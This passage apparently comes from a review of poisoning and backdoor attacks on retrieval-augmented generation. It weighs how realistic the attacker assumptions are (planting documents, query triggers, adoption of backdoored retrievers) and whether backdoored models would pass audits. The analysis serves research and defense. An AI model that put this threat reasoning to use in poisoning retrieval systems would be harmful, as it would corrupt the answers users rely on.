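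### Are the assumed attackers realistic?

Researchers disagree about which kinds of attacker access are plausible. Zhang and colleagues think it is often unrealistic to assume that an attacker can modify the retriever, especially when the victim uses a closed model or one from a trusted publisher. They consider it more practical for an attacker to plant text in sources that anyone can edit. They also say that *AgentPoison* requires the attacker to know the stored records.

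Other critics object to attacks that depend on the user's query. Chaturvedi and colleagues argue that attackers rarely control what users type. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* criticises tests that require optimised tokens in the query or assume the malicious text is already in the language model's context. *Sweeping Promptable Spoofs under the DirtyRAG* calls it unrealistic to require even knowledge of the query, since an attacker might have to monitor conversations and plant a passage before the system answers. This objection seems too strong for common questions, which an attacker can guess.

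Researchers make most of these criticisms while introducing a new attack, so they have an incentive to portray earlier ones as impractical. They also sometimes misdescribe the earlier attacks. Chaturvedi and colleagues, for example, list *BadRAG* and *Phantom* among attacks that retrain the retriever, but both leave it unchanged. Their own attack still assumes that the attacker can plant documents and that users will adopt the template.

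The objection about natural queries applies only to rare tokens and optimised phrases. A trained backdoor with a natural trigger rests on a different doubtful assumption, that a victim will adopt the attacker's retriever or data. Teams that use an embedding service from a large provider are poor targets, but those that download whichever little-known model scores highest on a public benchmark are more exposed.

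People are unlikely to adopt a backdoored model unless it performs well. In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that only backdoors that would pass a normal audit are worth defending against, and that many in the research literature would fail one. They backdoored a few hundred language models with common fine-tuning methods. Scores on one test of truthfulness changed by −7.5 to +10 points, and many of the models became easier to jailbreak with unrelated tokens.

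The retriever experiments suggest that this objection is weaker for search. Xu and colleagues' backdoored retrievers did about as well as the originals on questions without the trigger. But a team comparing several retrievers would probably reject Long and colleagues' backdoored Contriever and the BiasRAG retriever on performance alone.
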